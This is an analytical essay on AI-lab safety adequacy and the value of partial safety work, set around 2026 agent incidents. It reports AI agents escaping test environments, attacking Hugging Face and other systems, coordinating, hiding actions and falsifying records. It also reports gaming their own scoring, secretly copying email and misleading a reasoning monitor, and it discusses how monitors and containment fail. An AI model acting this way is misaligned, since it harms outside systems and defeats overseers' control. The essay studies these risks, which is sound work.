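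California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, citing at least 80 incidents and alleging that the company knew of the danger but did not properly isolate its experimental systems. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI denies systematic neglect and argues that all major developers face such risks. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside research groups, including METR, examine its internal systems, but it keeps the right to withhold material.

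### Whether the labs failed alike

A supporter of the pass-fail conception can argue that labs with very different reputations failed in much the same way, so none of them has reached the bar. Anthropic is the strongest example because it scored highest in SaferAI's ratings. In April it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. But Anthropic admits that its security work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. If a lab is only as good as its weakest dimension, Anthropic was inadequate despite its efforts elsewhere.

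Its reputation may also have been based on good intentions and a careful manner, which are different from the specific skill of containing a dangerous AI. A commenter on *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* recalls asking somebody which organizations counted as adequate and getting a list of ones that seemed trustworthy in general. The list included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and which the commenter did not consider a high-reliability organization at all.

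However, the incidents are not independent pieces of evidence. The labs had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do, and the tests rewarded persistence in getting around obstacles. One partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred. A shared bad practice could therefore explain much of the pattern.

The failures also differed in severity. Anthropic found no sign that its agents had coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they did, whereas OpenAI's agents did both. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they checked. Anthropic suspects that repairing its training environments prevented worse behavior. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and interfered with its own scoring.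 Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

This experiment is some of the best evidence for the graded conception, because it varies one practice and shows a large difference in behaviour. However, a company was testing its own explanation for having done better than a rival, the attacks took place only in simulation, and the comparison model was trained only on flawed environments selected for the purpose. The experiment also covers only present models, so it does not address Yudkowsky's doubts about much more capable ones.

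The incidents are stronger evidence about how adequate the labs are than about the shape of the success curve. The labs were already inadequate by Yudkowsky's standards before July, and Karnofsky expected even the best of them to have imperfect security. Suppose someone gave the two conceptions equal odds at the start of 2026, and thought incidents like these 95 percent likely on the pass-fail conception and 80 percent likely on the graded one. The incidents should raise that person's probability for the pass-fail conception from 50 to 54 percent.

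### Why the harm stayed small

On the opposite reading, nobody died, and the labs found and disclosed the failures and improved their practices, even though none had reached Yudkowsky's "adequate" level. But OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which faded when many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended at once, and other agents carried on inside OpenAI's systems for another week. The harm was also limited because the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, a pass mark on a test, and a system trying to gain lasting power would not have stopped there.

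High reliability researchers warn against taking comfort from such an outcome, because they think a near miss shows that something is wrong with the system even if nothing crashed. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, labs have had a failure that did little damage shortly before far more damaging ones become possible.

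The better argument for partial measures is that useful safeguards already existed. OpenAI recreated the test and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In July it was already using similar monitors elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests. Extending them to the tests would have been far easier than meeting all six of Yudkowsky's criteria.

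These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders have not confirmed them. The METR investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies, OpenAI's own investigation or most of the earlier warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they note. OpenAI had already studied the incident when it judged how well its monitors would have caught it, and a monitor does better when its makers know what to look for. Across tens of thousands of runs, even a hundredfold reduction might leave one agent that starts the trouble. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to obstruct it, but this did not prevent the breach.

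In Anthropic's tests, its new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the target as a simulation. A safeguard that a model's reasoning can mislead may get weaker as models become more persuasive. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

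The two older theories explain the July attack equally well. On high reliability theory, OpenAI ignored small failures for weeks, and a company that routinely investigated them would have stopped the agents in May. On Perrow's theory, the warnings stand out only in hindsight, and thousands of agents sharing one complicated system were bound to find a combination of flaws that nobody had foreseen. Another case, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18, fits Perrow's point about safety devices. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. OpenAI is not sure what caused the behaviour, but thinks it may have been training meant to make its models resist manipulation.

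### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Nobody has died in an AI takeover, and a supporter of the graded conception might count this in the labs' favour. Suppose the labs have released 20 major models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 14 percent risk, there would still be a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so 20 releases are too few to rule out a risk that high with confidence. A clean record over the 10,000 occasions that Roberts's standard calls for would rule out, with the same confidence, a risk above about 0.03 percent per occasion.

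Even this overstates what the record shows, because it treats every release as a real test. If the first 20 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, humanity would have survived them however badly the labs behaved. Survival up to now would then be nearly certain under both conceptions, so it can't favour either. Extinction also creates a selection effect, since nobody would be left to observe it. For similar reasons, Sagan's close calls are more informative than the absence of a nuclear accident, and the incidents of 2026 more informative than the absence of an AI catastrophe.

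### What would count against each conception

The pass-fail conception faces a harder problem, because if no lab has ever reached the bar, nobody has seen what happens above it. The only direct way to check the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain below the bar is to run the risk. Barnett and his colleagues, who called MIRI's arguments unfalsifiable, could raise this objection to any bar that no institution has met.

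The charge is fair for the conception as a whole, but some of its supporting claims imply predictions about the near future. One is that lessons from weak systems do not carry over to strong ones. Anthropic has begun to collect evidence on this. It rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. It also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, on a test not used in training. These improvements extended at least a little beyond the cases that prompted them. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the scenario was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. If such gains persisted in much more capable models,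 the pass-fail conception would lose one of its main supports.

Another claim is that careless leaders will not become careful. The August pauses count slightly against it, since OpenAI says they came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research, and Arnold had explained why a company would find it hard to stop. But both labs paused after embarrassing failures, and for weeks rather than the year or more that Yudkowsky thinks alignment would need. Anthropic has since resumed most of the training. A long pause that a lab began on its own, before any public incident and while rivals were catching up, would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

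Supporters of the graded conception can also make their view untestable by replying to every incident that it would have been worse without the safeguards. To avoid this, they need to state in advance what the safeguards should achieve. If a lab expects a new measure to cut serious escapes from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 runs should produce about one escape instead of ten. It would count against the graded conception if labs adopted dozens of such measures and serious escapes stayed as common and became more harmful with each generation of models. It would also count against it if every new safeguard stopped the last failure but the next came from somewhere nobody had thought to protect. Anthropic's experience with evaluations in 2026 is one instance of this second pattern.

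Checking such predictions requires better records than labs now publish, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. A rise from a handful to thousands could reflect worse behaviour or better searching. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three serious cases. A fourth had already come to light by the time it widened the search to 481 million records, which turned up no others of similar severity. That is mildly reassuring, though most of those records came from runs in which a model had no opportunity to attack anybody.

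METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Such a log could show whether a given safeguard makes serious failures rarer among models of similar ability. But it would cover only models that people had already run and survived, so someone who thinks the danger lies in more capable models could accept every entry and still hold the pass-fail conception.

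## When nobody knows where the bar is

People who believe in a bar have to judge improvements without knowing whether a given one would carry a lab over it.

Suppose the success curve really is a step from 0 to 1 at the bar, b. Let F(x) be the probability, for someone who doesn't know where the bar is, that b lies at or below x. A lab at level a survives if b is at or below a, so for that person

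chance of survival at level a = F(a)

gain from an improvement d = F(a₀ + d) − F(a₀)

The gain equals the probability that the bar lies between the old level and the new one. For a small improvement, it is about d × f(a₀), where f is the density of F, meaning the amount of probability per unit of adequacy at that point. Anyone whose uncertainty covers a wide range of levels therefore faces a smooth curve, however sharp the real bar is. (If the chance of survival is 1 percent below the bar and 95 percent above it, every gain shrinks by 6 percent.)

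Suppose a lab is at 20 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. If the bar is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, raising the lab to 25 adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival, even though there is a 95 percent chance that the work makes no difference. Someone certain that the bar lies between 60 and 100 would expect no benefit from the same work, or from the next 35 units. Past 60, each unit would add 2.5 points if the bar is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

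A supporter of the pass-fail conception could object that these 5 points only measure ignorance, since the work either carried the lab over the bar or did nothing. That is true, but the lab has to decide whether to do the work before anyone knows which. A patient considering a drug that cures one person in twenty is in the same position. So even someone who believes in a literal step has to value improvements as the graded conception does, unless they think the bar is almost certainly out of reach.

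### Problems of unknown difficulty

How much an improvement is worth depends on how people spread their uncertainty about where the bar is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method for problems such as fusion power, whose difficulty nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. He assumes that each problem has a threshold of effort that solves it completely, and that anything less doesn't solve it at all. As a test of deep ignorance, he suggests that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the threshold.

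He then treats every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold, which is called a log-uniform distribution. If the range runs from x to y, the chance that z units of effort are enough is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With a range from 1 to 1,000 units, each doubling adds log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10 points. (Each tenfold stretch then has a 33 percent chance of containing the threshold, slightly over Cotton-Barratt's limit, but he allows people to adjust the limit.)

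| Effort so far | Chance that it is enough | Gain from one more unit | Gain from doubling | Gain from doubling, after learning that the effort so far was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 33% | 1.4 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 67% | 0.14 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| 500 | 90% | 0.03 points | 10 points | 100 points |

The last column is a problem for the pass-fail conception. Learning that a lab is still below the bar rules out the lowest positions the bar could have had, which makes the next doubling of effort more valuable. A lab that has put in 100 units and is certainly inadequate gains 30 points by doubling its effort. Supporters of the pass-fail conception therefore have to show that labs are far below the bar, not just below it.

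The 30-point gain depends on 1,000 units certainly being enough. If that upper limit is a million units instead, the same doubling adds 7.5 points. The thousandfold difference in the limit changes the gain only by a factor of four because the formula uses logarithms.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt describes two cases in which extra work is worth almost nothing. A problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or it may be certain to be hard, like sending people to other stars, so that success is not yet plausible. The pass-fail conception amounts to the claim that making a lab adequate is one of these two kinds of problem.

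A known minimum has a similar effect. If a task includes a routine part that is sure to take 1,000 units, the first 1,000 units do not raise the chance of success, however uncertain the rest of the task may be. Yudkowsky expects that a project with a working AGI will need at least another year to align it. If that were certain, extending a lab's lead from three months to nine would add nothing. But he presents the year as part of the most likely scenario, and any chance that nine months would be enough gives the extension some value.

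The level of adequacy that matters is the one a lab has reached when AI becomes dangerous. As Cotton-Barratt notes, an extra $100 for fusion research has almost no chance of solving the problem today, but it adds to a growing total. Similarly, an improvement that leaves a lab well short of the bar this year could determine whether it clears the bar later, if the lab keeps the improvement and adds to it. The pass-fail conception therefore depends on a forecast that labs will still be far below the bar when AI becomes dangerous.

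### A lab's own reasoning

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario for how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has drawn the same range as a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science) in between.

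Better safety methods change the chance of catastrophe mainly in intermediate scenarios, where Anthropic expects its research to matter most. Suppose, with invented weights, that optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and that in the intermediate ones the threshold is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 units of effort. Each doubling of effort within that range then adds about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of meeting the threshold, instead of the 10 it would add if an intermediate scenario were certain. The gain shrinks if the lab becomes either more pessimistic or more optimistic, because both changes take probability away from the intermediate scenarios.

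For the pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic plans instead to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster, and to raise the alarm so that institutions stop dangerous development. A supporter of the pass-fail conception can endorse this plan, since it could help even if no lab could reach the bar.

Anthropic also writes that it should act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. This caution can conflict with its research programme. The company argues that it has to work with frontier models to do useful safety research, and acknowledges that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous AI. Suppose training a new model for this research raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points in intermediate scenarios, makes no difference in optimistic ones, and lowers it by 12 points in pessimistic ones because governments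 have less time to act. If the three kinds of scenario are given equal weight, the new model lowers the overall chance of survival by 1 point.

The formula for the unknown bar assumes that an improvement never makes anything worse, so it doesn't cover training a more capable model to study it. Requiring two people to authorize access to a model's weights comes closer to meeting that assumption. A company that sells more capable models also has an interest in choosing weightings that favour training them, and nobody has measurements that would prove those weightings wrong.

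### Chickens and T-shirts

Philosophers have a similar dispute about buying factory-farmed chicken. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Critics complain that this view can't condemn buying a chicken, because one purchase doesn't change how many the farms raise.

Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time customers buy 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered, the same as the average effect. He also describes a fishing village where the stock collapses if people catch more than a certain number of fish, and nobody knows the number.

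Suppose 30 equal steps separate today's labs from Yudkowsky's "adequate" level, and that taking all of them would add 60 percentage points to the chance of survival. The steps then add an average of 2 points each, so a lab with no idea where the bar is should expect about 2 points from its next step.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, responds with the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 a month and for many years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer can't know exactly how many shirts Richard will sell, but the chance that one purchase crosses this threshold, taking sales from 18,000 to 18,001, is far below the 1 in 5,000 that would make its expected effect one extra shirt printed.

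Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on the expected distance to the tipping point than on the number of people involved. The distance needn't be large, as long as people can rely on it. He compares this to voting in a large election when reliable information shows one candidate ahead. In the lab example, someone who knew that the bar was among the last 10 steps would expect nothing from the first 20 and 6 points from each of the last 10.

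Kagan had already conceded that if callers with perfect information told him the butcher's trigger and the day's exact sales, he might know that buying a chicken would do no harm. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about how much ordinary shoppers know.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, argue that shoppers know too little for Budolfson's objection to work. Production may respond to sales in jumps, but a shopper doesn't know how close total sales are to a jump, and this uncertainty pulls the expected effect of one purchase towards the average. They cite an estimate that farms produce about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra one that people buy. They calculate that one purchase leads to at least 0.68 extra chickens in expectation if the shopper's estimate of yearly American consumption has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens. Richard's customers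 are an exception because their uncertainty about his sales is very small compared with the distance to his threshold.

The pass-fail conception describes a single bar, and a lab could be very far from it, whereas the butcher's orders recur, so a shopper is never more than 25 purchases from a threshold. That makes a lab's position more like that of Richard's customers, but only if somebody knows as much about the bar as those customers know about his printing.

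### What could show that the bar is far off

Richard's customers know his usual sales and what would make him print more. Labs are less sure of where they stand, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. There are no past cases from which to learn where the bar is.

Confidence that the bar is far off would therefore have to come mostly from theory, such as Yudkowsky's arguments that lessons from weak systems won't carry over to strong ones. Theory can sometimes justify such confidence, as it does when physicists rule out all perpetual motion machines without testing every design.

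But the theory has to be extremely reliable. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in a theory on which the next doubling of effort is useless, and accepts the estimate of 10 points if the theory is wrong. The doubling is then worth 1 point. At 99 percent confidence it is worth 0.1 points, and at 99.9 percent, 0.01. Centuries of experiments support the physics that rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has been able to test a theory about superintelligent AI on an actual one. A pessimist can fairly reply that if the theory is wrong, alignment may be so easy that the doubling is unnecessary. If someone with 90 percent confidence in the theory gives half of the remaining 10 percent to that possibility, the doubling is worth 0.5 points instead of 1.

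Experience with existing models can also shift the probabilities a little. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the chance that training a model purely to predict text would turn it into an agent with goals of its own at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10 percent, because this hasn't happened even as models have grown much larger. However, the author never expected most of the difficulty to come from this danger, and thinks that difficulty could still appear. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that good signs of this kind could last until very powerful AI exists, as Yudkowsky also argues.

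### Bensinger's warning

Uncertainty about the bar can also tempt researchers to work only on scenarios where their work would succeed. In a 2022 comment under Yudkowsky's list, Bensinger complained that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was relying on unrealistically optimistic assumptions, such as that the first AI systems powerful enough to decide the outcome would be safe by default. In MIRI's view, research built on these assumptions can't help in the most likely world. Bensinger would prefer long shots that, if they succeeded, would help in that world. He agrees that both kinds of research deserve some effort, but warns against making a habit of "assuming your way out of mainline reality". He thinks that freely making several such assumptions dooms a project.

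Weighting by probability answers part of this complaint. A researcher who gives an assumption a 30 percent chance, and counts only 30 percent of the benefit, hasn't assumed the other possibilities away. The arithmetic also supports Bensinger's point about multiple assumptions. Suppose a project would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival if three assumptions all held, each with a 30 percent chance. If the assumptions are independent, the expected gain is about 0.5 points. If they are either all true or all false, because all three would follow from alignment being fairly easy, the expected gain is 6 points.

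The 20 points may be too high, since an assumption that makes research likely to succeed can also make it unnecessary. If the first powerful systems are safe by default, labs are already over the bar, and better methods for making them safe add little. The research matters most if the bar is slightly higher than labs would otherwise reach. A researcher who sees a 30 percent chance that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks may see only a few percent chance that the bar is in that narrow range.

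Crowding lowers the value further, because in Cotton-Barratt's model each extra unit of effort adds less as total effort grows. If almost the whole field is working on the hopeful possibilities, as Bensinger believed in 2022, another researcher there adds less than the same person would have added when nobody was working on them.

His complaint is about research, and it applies less directly to how a lab is run. A rule requiring two people to authorize access to the weights doesn't depend on any theory of alignment. But security is worth most to a lab that can align its AI, so anyone who expects a large benefit from the rule has to consider how likely the lab is to be able to do that.

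## What each conception says safety work is worth

The simplest measure of a piece of safety work is its marginal value, the number of percentage points it adds to the probability of survival. By this measure, someone who puts today's labs at the bottom of the success curve must regard nearly all work inside them as worthless. This is discouraging, and it makes good work hard to tell from bad, because both add almost nothing. In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a measure by which work at the bottom of the curve still earns credit.

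### Dignity and log-odds

His essay "Death with Dignity" starts from the premise that humanity isn't going to solve alignment. People may find it hard to keep working, he writes, when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggests that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measures by the log-odds of survival:

L = log₂(P / (1 − P))

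Here P is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is a bit, and a project adds one bit if it doubles the odds. One bit raises a chance of one in a million to two in a million, a chance of 25 percent to 40, and a chance of 50 percent to 67. The gain ranges from 0.0001 to 17 percentage points, but each project earns the same dignity. (The essay appeared on April 1. According to a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, the jokes were the title, which announced dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer, which pretended that the rest was a joke.)

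One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah's research on what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expects that, at best, it will let somebody at DeepMind warn that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know how to build a model that wouldn't deceive them, rivals would be close behind, and management would continue the project anyway. Humanity's chance of survival would still be practically zero, but Yudkowsky thinks it would die with more dignity if someone had given the warning.

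Yudkowsky also had practical reasons for choosing log-odds. With log-odds, people get credit for work in the world they actually believe in, so nobody has to resort to the optimistic assumptions that Bensinger warned about. Bits also add up, so ten projects worth two bits each would raise humanity's chances from one in a million to about even. Yudkowsky expects only a handful of projects worth a few bits each, followed by more bad news. But if the problem turns out easier than he thinks, humanity's ability to take advantage of that will depend on the work it has already done.

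A reader who disagreed with most of the essay's factual claims liked the measure for another reason: people with very different expectations can agree on how many bits a discovery is worth. After a research breakthrough, someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent might lower it to 10 percent, and someone who had put it at 99 percent might lower it to 98. The first sees a gain of 10 percentage points and the second a gain of 1, but both think the odds of survival have roughly doubled. Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a random guess ten times as likely to work, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

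This agreement depends on the logistic curve. Suppose alignment research has to reach some unknown threshold of quality, and luck moves the final quality up or down. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, each extra unit of average quality adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold is. Under the more familiar normal distribution, the number of bits depends on how far the average is from the threshold, so the optimist and the pessimist would disagree about the bits too. Raising the average by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 5 if the average starts at the threshold, and by about 110 if it starts five standard deviations below.

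### Objections to the measure

One critic pointed out that using log-odds leads to inconsistent choices under uncertainty. A coin toss between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival is better than a known 0.5 percent chance, since it gives 0.55 percent overall. But anyone who averages the log-odds of the two outcomes will rate the coin toss no higher than a known 0.32 percent chance. Using the measure can even discourage people from learning more. Suppose someone who puts survival at 10 percent could find out whether the true figure is 1 percent or 19 percent. Finding out would harm nobody, but it would lower the average log-odds to the level of a 4.6 percent chance.

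Yudkowsky answered that people should try to maximize the probability of success in the long run, but its log-odds in the short run while that probability is very low. He compared this to betting only a fraction of one's money when more bets are coming. A gambler in that position should refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all their money and a 49 percent chance of bankruptcy, even though it is favourable on average. The goal is still survival, and log-odds are a rule of thumb for making progress now when any benefit would come much later.

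He seems to have used percentage points to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when humanity's chance seemed to be around 50 percent, because effort matters more where the success curve is steeper. If only bits counted, a bit earned in 2022 would have been worth as much as one earned in that earlier period.

The value of bits earned at the bottom depends on how many more will follow. For Coral's drone company, nine fivefold improvements raise the chance of success from one in a million to 66 percent, but any eight of them raise it only to 28 percent. If the other eight are going to happen, the first improvement is worth 38 percentage points, as much as the ninth. If there is only a 1 percent chance of the other eight, and otherwise none of them happens, the first is worth about 0.4 points. A supporter of the graded conception can therefore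 value early work at a lab whose chance of success is still near zero, and a supporter of the pass-fail conception can reply that the later improvements aren't coming. Log-odds measure the progress made so far, but they can't settle whether those improvements will happen.

The word "dignity" also drew objections. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish is willing to assume that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximize its log-odds of survival, but he finds the proposed mindset depressing and doubts it would help him improve those odds. He suggests playing to your "outs" instead, a term from card games for the cards that could still win the hand for a losing player. A commenter worried that this could encourage reckless plans, because a desperate attempt at one out may ruin others that people haven't noticed.

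"Death with Dignity" also prompted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which questions whether people should trust Yudkowsky's premise. It argues that his older confident beliefs about technology turned out to be wrong, and that at least some of those still unresolved look overconfident in hindsight.

### Two projects compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much the starting probability of survival matters. Project X improves a weak lab and multiplies humanity's odds of survival by 1.5. Project Y campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. It has a 1 percent chance of success, and success would raise the probability of survival to 70 percent.

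| Probability of survival at the start | Gain from X | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00005 points | 0.70 points |
| 1.4% | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |
| 25% | 8.3 points | 0.45 points |

The top row shows the pass-fail conception and the bottom row shows a pessimistic version of the graded one. Few people should be certain of either. Someone who thinks the pass-fail conception has a 90 percent chance of being right and the pessimistic graded one has a 10 percent chance should expect 0.83 points from X and about 0.68 from Y. X is therefore the better project for a person who thinks humanity has only a 2.5 percent chance of surviving. But if Y's chance of success were 2 percent, Y would add about 1.35 points and be the better project.

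| Chance that the campaign for a halt succeeds | Confidence in the top row needed to prefer Y |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 84% |
| 10% | 35% |

Pessimism alone does not favour Y. To favour Y, a person must be nearly certain that labs are on the floor or have good reason to think the campaign could succeed.

Nobody can measure the campaign's chance of success. *On expected utility, part 2* discusses why it can make sense to take a small chance of a large gain even though you will probably lose. A reader replied that in a real emergency they might choose to save one life for certain rather than take a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000, because they would doubt the 1 percent figure. The same doubt applies to X. If improving the lab multiplies the odds by only 1.05, X adds 0.9 points at a starting chance of 25 percent. Someone who is 90 percent confident in the top row should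 then expect less than 0.1 points from X, compared with 0.68 from Y.

Log-odds and percentage points rank options the same way if one calculates each option's overall probability of survival before converting it to log-odds. From a starting probability of one in a million, X adds 0.6 bits and Y adds nearly 13. The ranking changes if one instead averages the bits over Y's two possible outcomes. Y has a 1 percent chance of achieving a halt worth about 21 bits, which averages to about 0.2 bits, so X looks almost three times as good as Y. Yet Y adds 14,000 times as much to the probability of survival. Anyone who pursues dignity by averaging bits will therefore undervalue long shots when, on the pass-fail conception, long shots are the only options left.

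### Joining or leaving an inadequate lab

In 2025 Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher behind the toy model of safe deployment, joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Several people had already left OpenAI. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* counted about six who criticized the company's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving. Others in the discussion doubted that safety policies were the main reason for every departure.

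One former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leadership, rather than bad safety policies, was a significant factor in their decision to leave. They think it is very hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt now, and admit that many of the policies they and other safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show, with better security the clearest exception.

Shlegeris has talked to many people who left labs they considered reckless, and he says most found it very unpleasant to work there and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises staying if the company has very few safety staff. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. If each doubling of a safety team improves the odds by the same factor, the eleventh member adds nearly ten times as much as the 101st. He still sees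 a case for working at Anthropic on research that other companies could use.

The two conceptions can imply opposite choices for an employee. Suppose, generously, that one person's work multiplies humanity's odds of survival by 1.01, and that resigning in public would instead raise the chance of a halt from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. If the chance of survival starts at 25 percent, staying adds about 0.19 percentage points and resigning adds 0.045. If it starts at one in a million, staying adds practically nothing and resigning adds 0.07. But the pass-fail conception favors neither choice for a person who would resign quietly and change nothing outside the organization, because neither choice would affect survival.

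The benefit of staying could shrink. Commenters on the essay suggested that a company might stop information from flowing between teams, learn not to hire people who worry about misalignment, or move its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. It might also prevent staff from publishing evidence of risk. That would be a serious loss on either conception, since Shlegeris wants worried employees to gather such evidence partly to build political will, and an insider who can get it out contributes to both X and Y.

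### Security, new labs and a halt

Security work can also contribute to both projects. Even someone who thinks no lab could make good use of the extra time security provides may value it, because governments could enforce a halt more easily if fewer groups held the most capable models. If better security raised the chance of a successful halt from 1 to 1.2 percent, it would add 0.14 points even at the bottom of the curve.

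Founding a safer lab is harder to justify. If, as Yudkowsky believes, a careless lab would destroy the world soon after the careful ones held back, another careful lab is useless unless it can stop the careless ones. On the graded conception, it could even be harmful. Suppose four labs each have an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which gives humanity a 66 percent chance of survival. A fifth lab with a 95 percent chance lowers this to 62 percent, because it adds its own 5 percent risk of catastrophe. To offset that risk, it would have to raise each of the other labs' chances to about 91.2 percent, for example by developing safety practices that they copy.

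A safer lab might also hope that its rivals would let it go first. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay found it hard to imagine a lab yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, and perhaps even to one it considered responsible. Labs can't easily tell how far ahead a rival is, because some information about capabilities is private. The commenter suggested finding ways for a lab to prove its lead without helping others catch up, along with enforceable commitments to give way.

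MIRI has chosen Y. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, by an outside commentator, describes MIRI as believing that catastrophe is about 99 percent likely and that a halt probably won't happen, but that trying for one is the least hopeless option. Choosing Y is reasonable if the campaign has a fair chance of success. Someone could arrive at a 1 percent chance of survival by giving the 25 percent case a 4 percent chance of being right and treating the rest as hopeless. For that person, Y adds more than X if the campaign has more than about a half percent chance of success.

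That chance depends partly on whether MIRI is suited to policy work. One reader who welcomed MIRI's turn towards policy wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could adapt to work that needs different skills. Another obstacle is that policymakers, as MIRI itself observes, mostly make compromises. A compromise that slows AI development for a year would be a partial success on the graded conception, but it may be worth nothing to someone who thinks only a complete halt can prevent catastrophe.

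### When partial improvements do harm

The comparison so far assumes that improving a lab either helps or does nothing. An improvement could also make catastrophe more likely by giving people false assurance, speeding up the release of more capable AI, or making a reckless company look responsible.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains open, but they may well deploy one with illegible problems unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, much like work on capabilities, has low or even negative value for preventing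 catastrophe. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

His examples of legible problems include models that express a desire for human extinction or help terrorists on request. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists problems he has tried to bring to people's attention. One is that the economy after AGI may concentrate power and resources. Another is that AIs may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

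Carlsmith's move to Anthropic led Dai to the argument. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, and was puzzled that the news made him feel bad. He decided what he really wanted was more people working on illegible problems.

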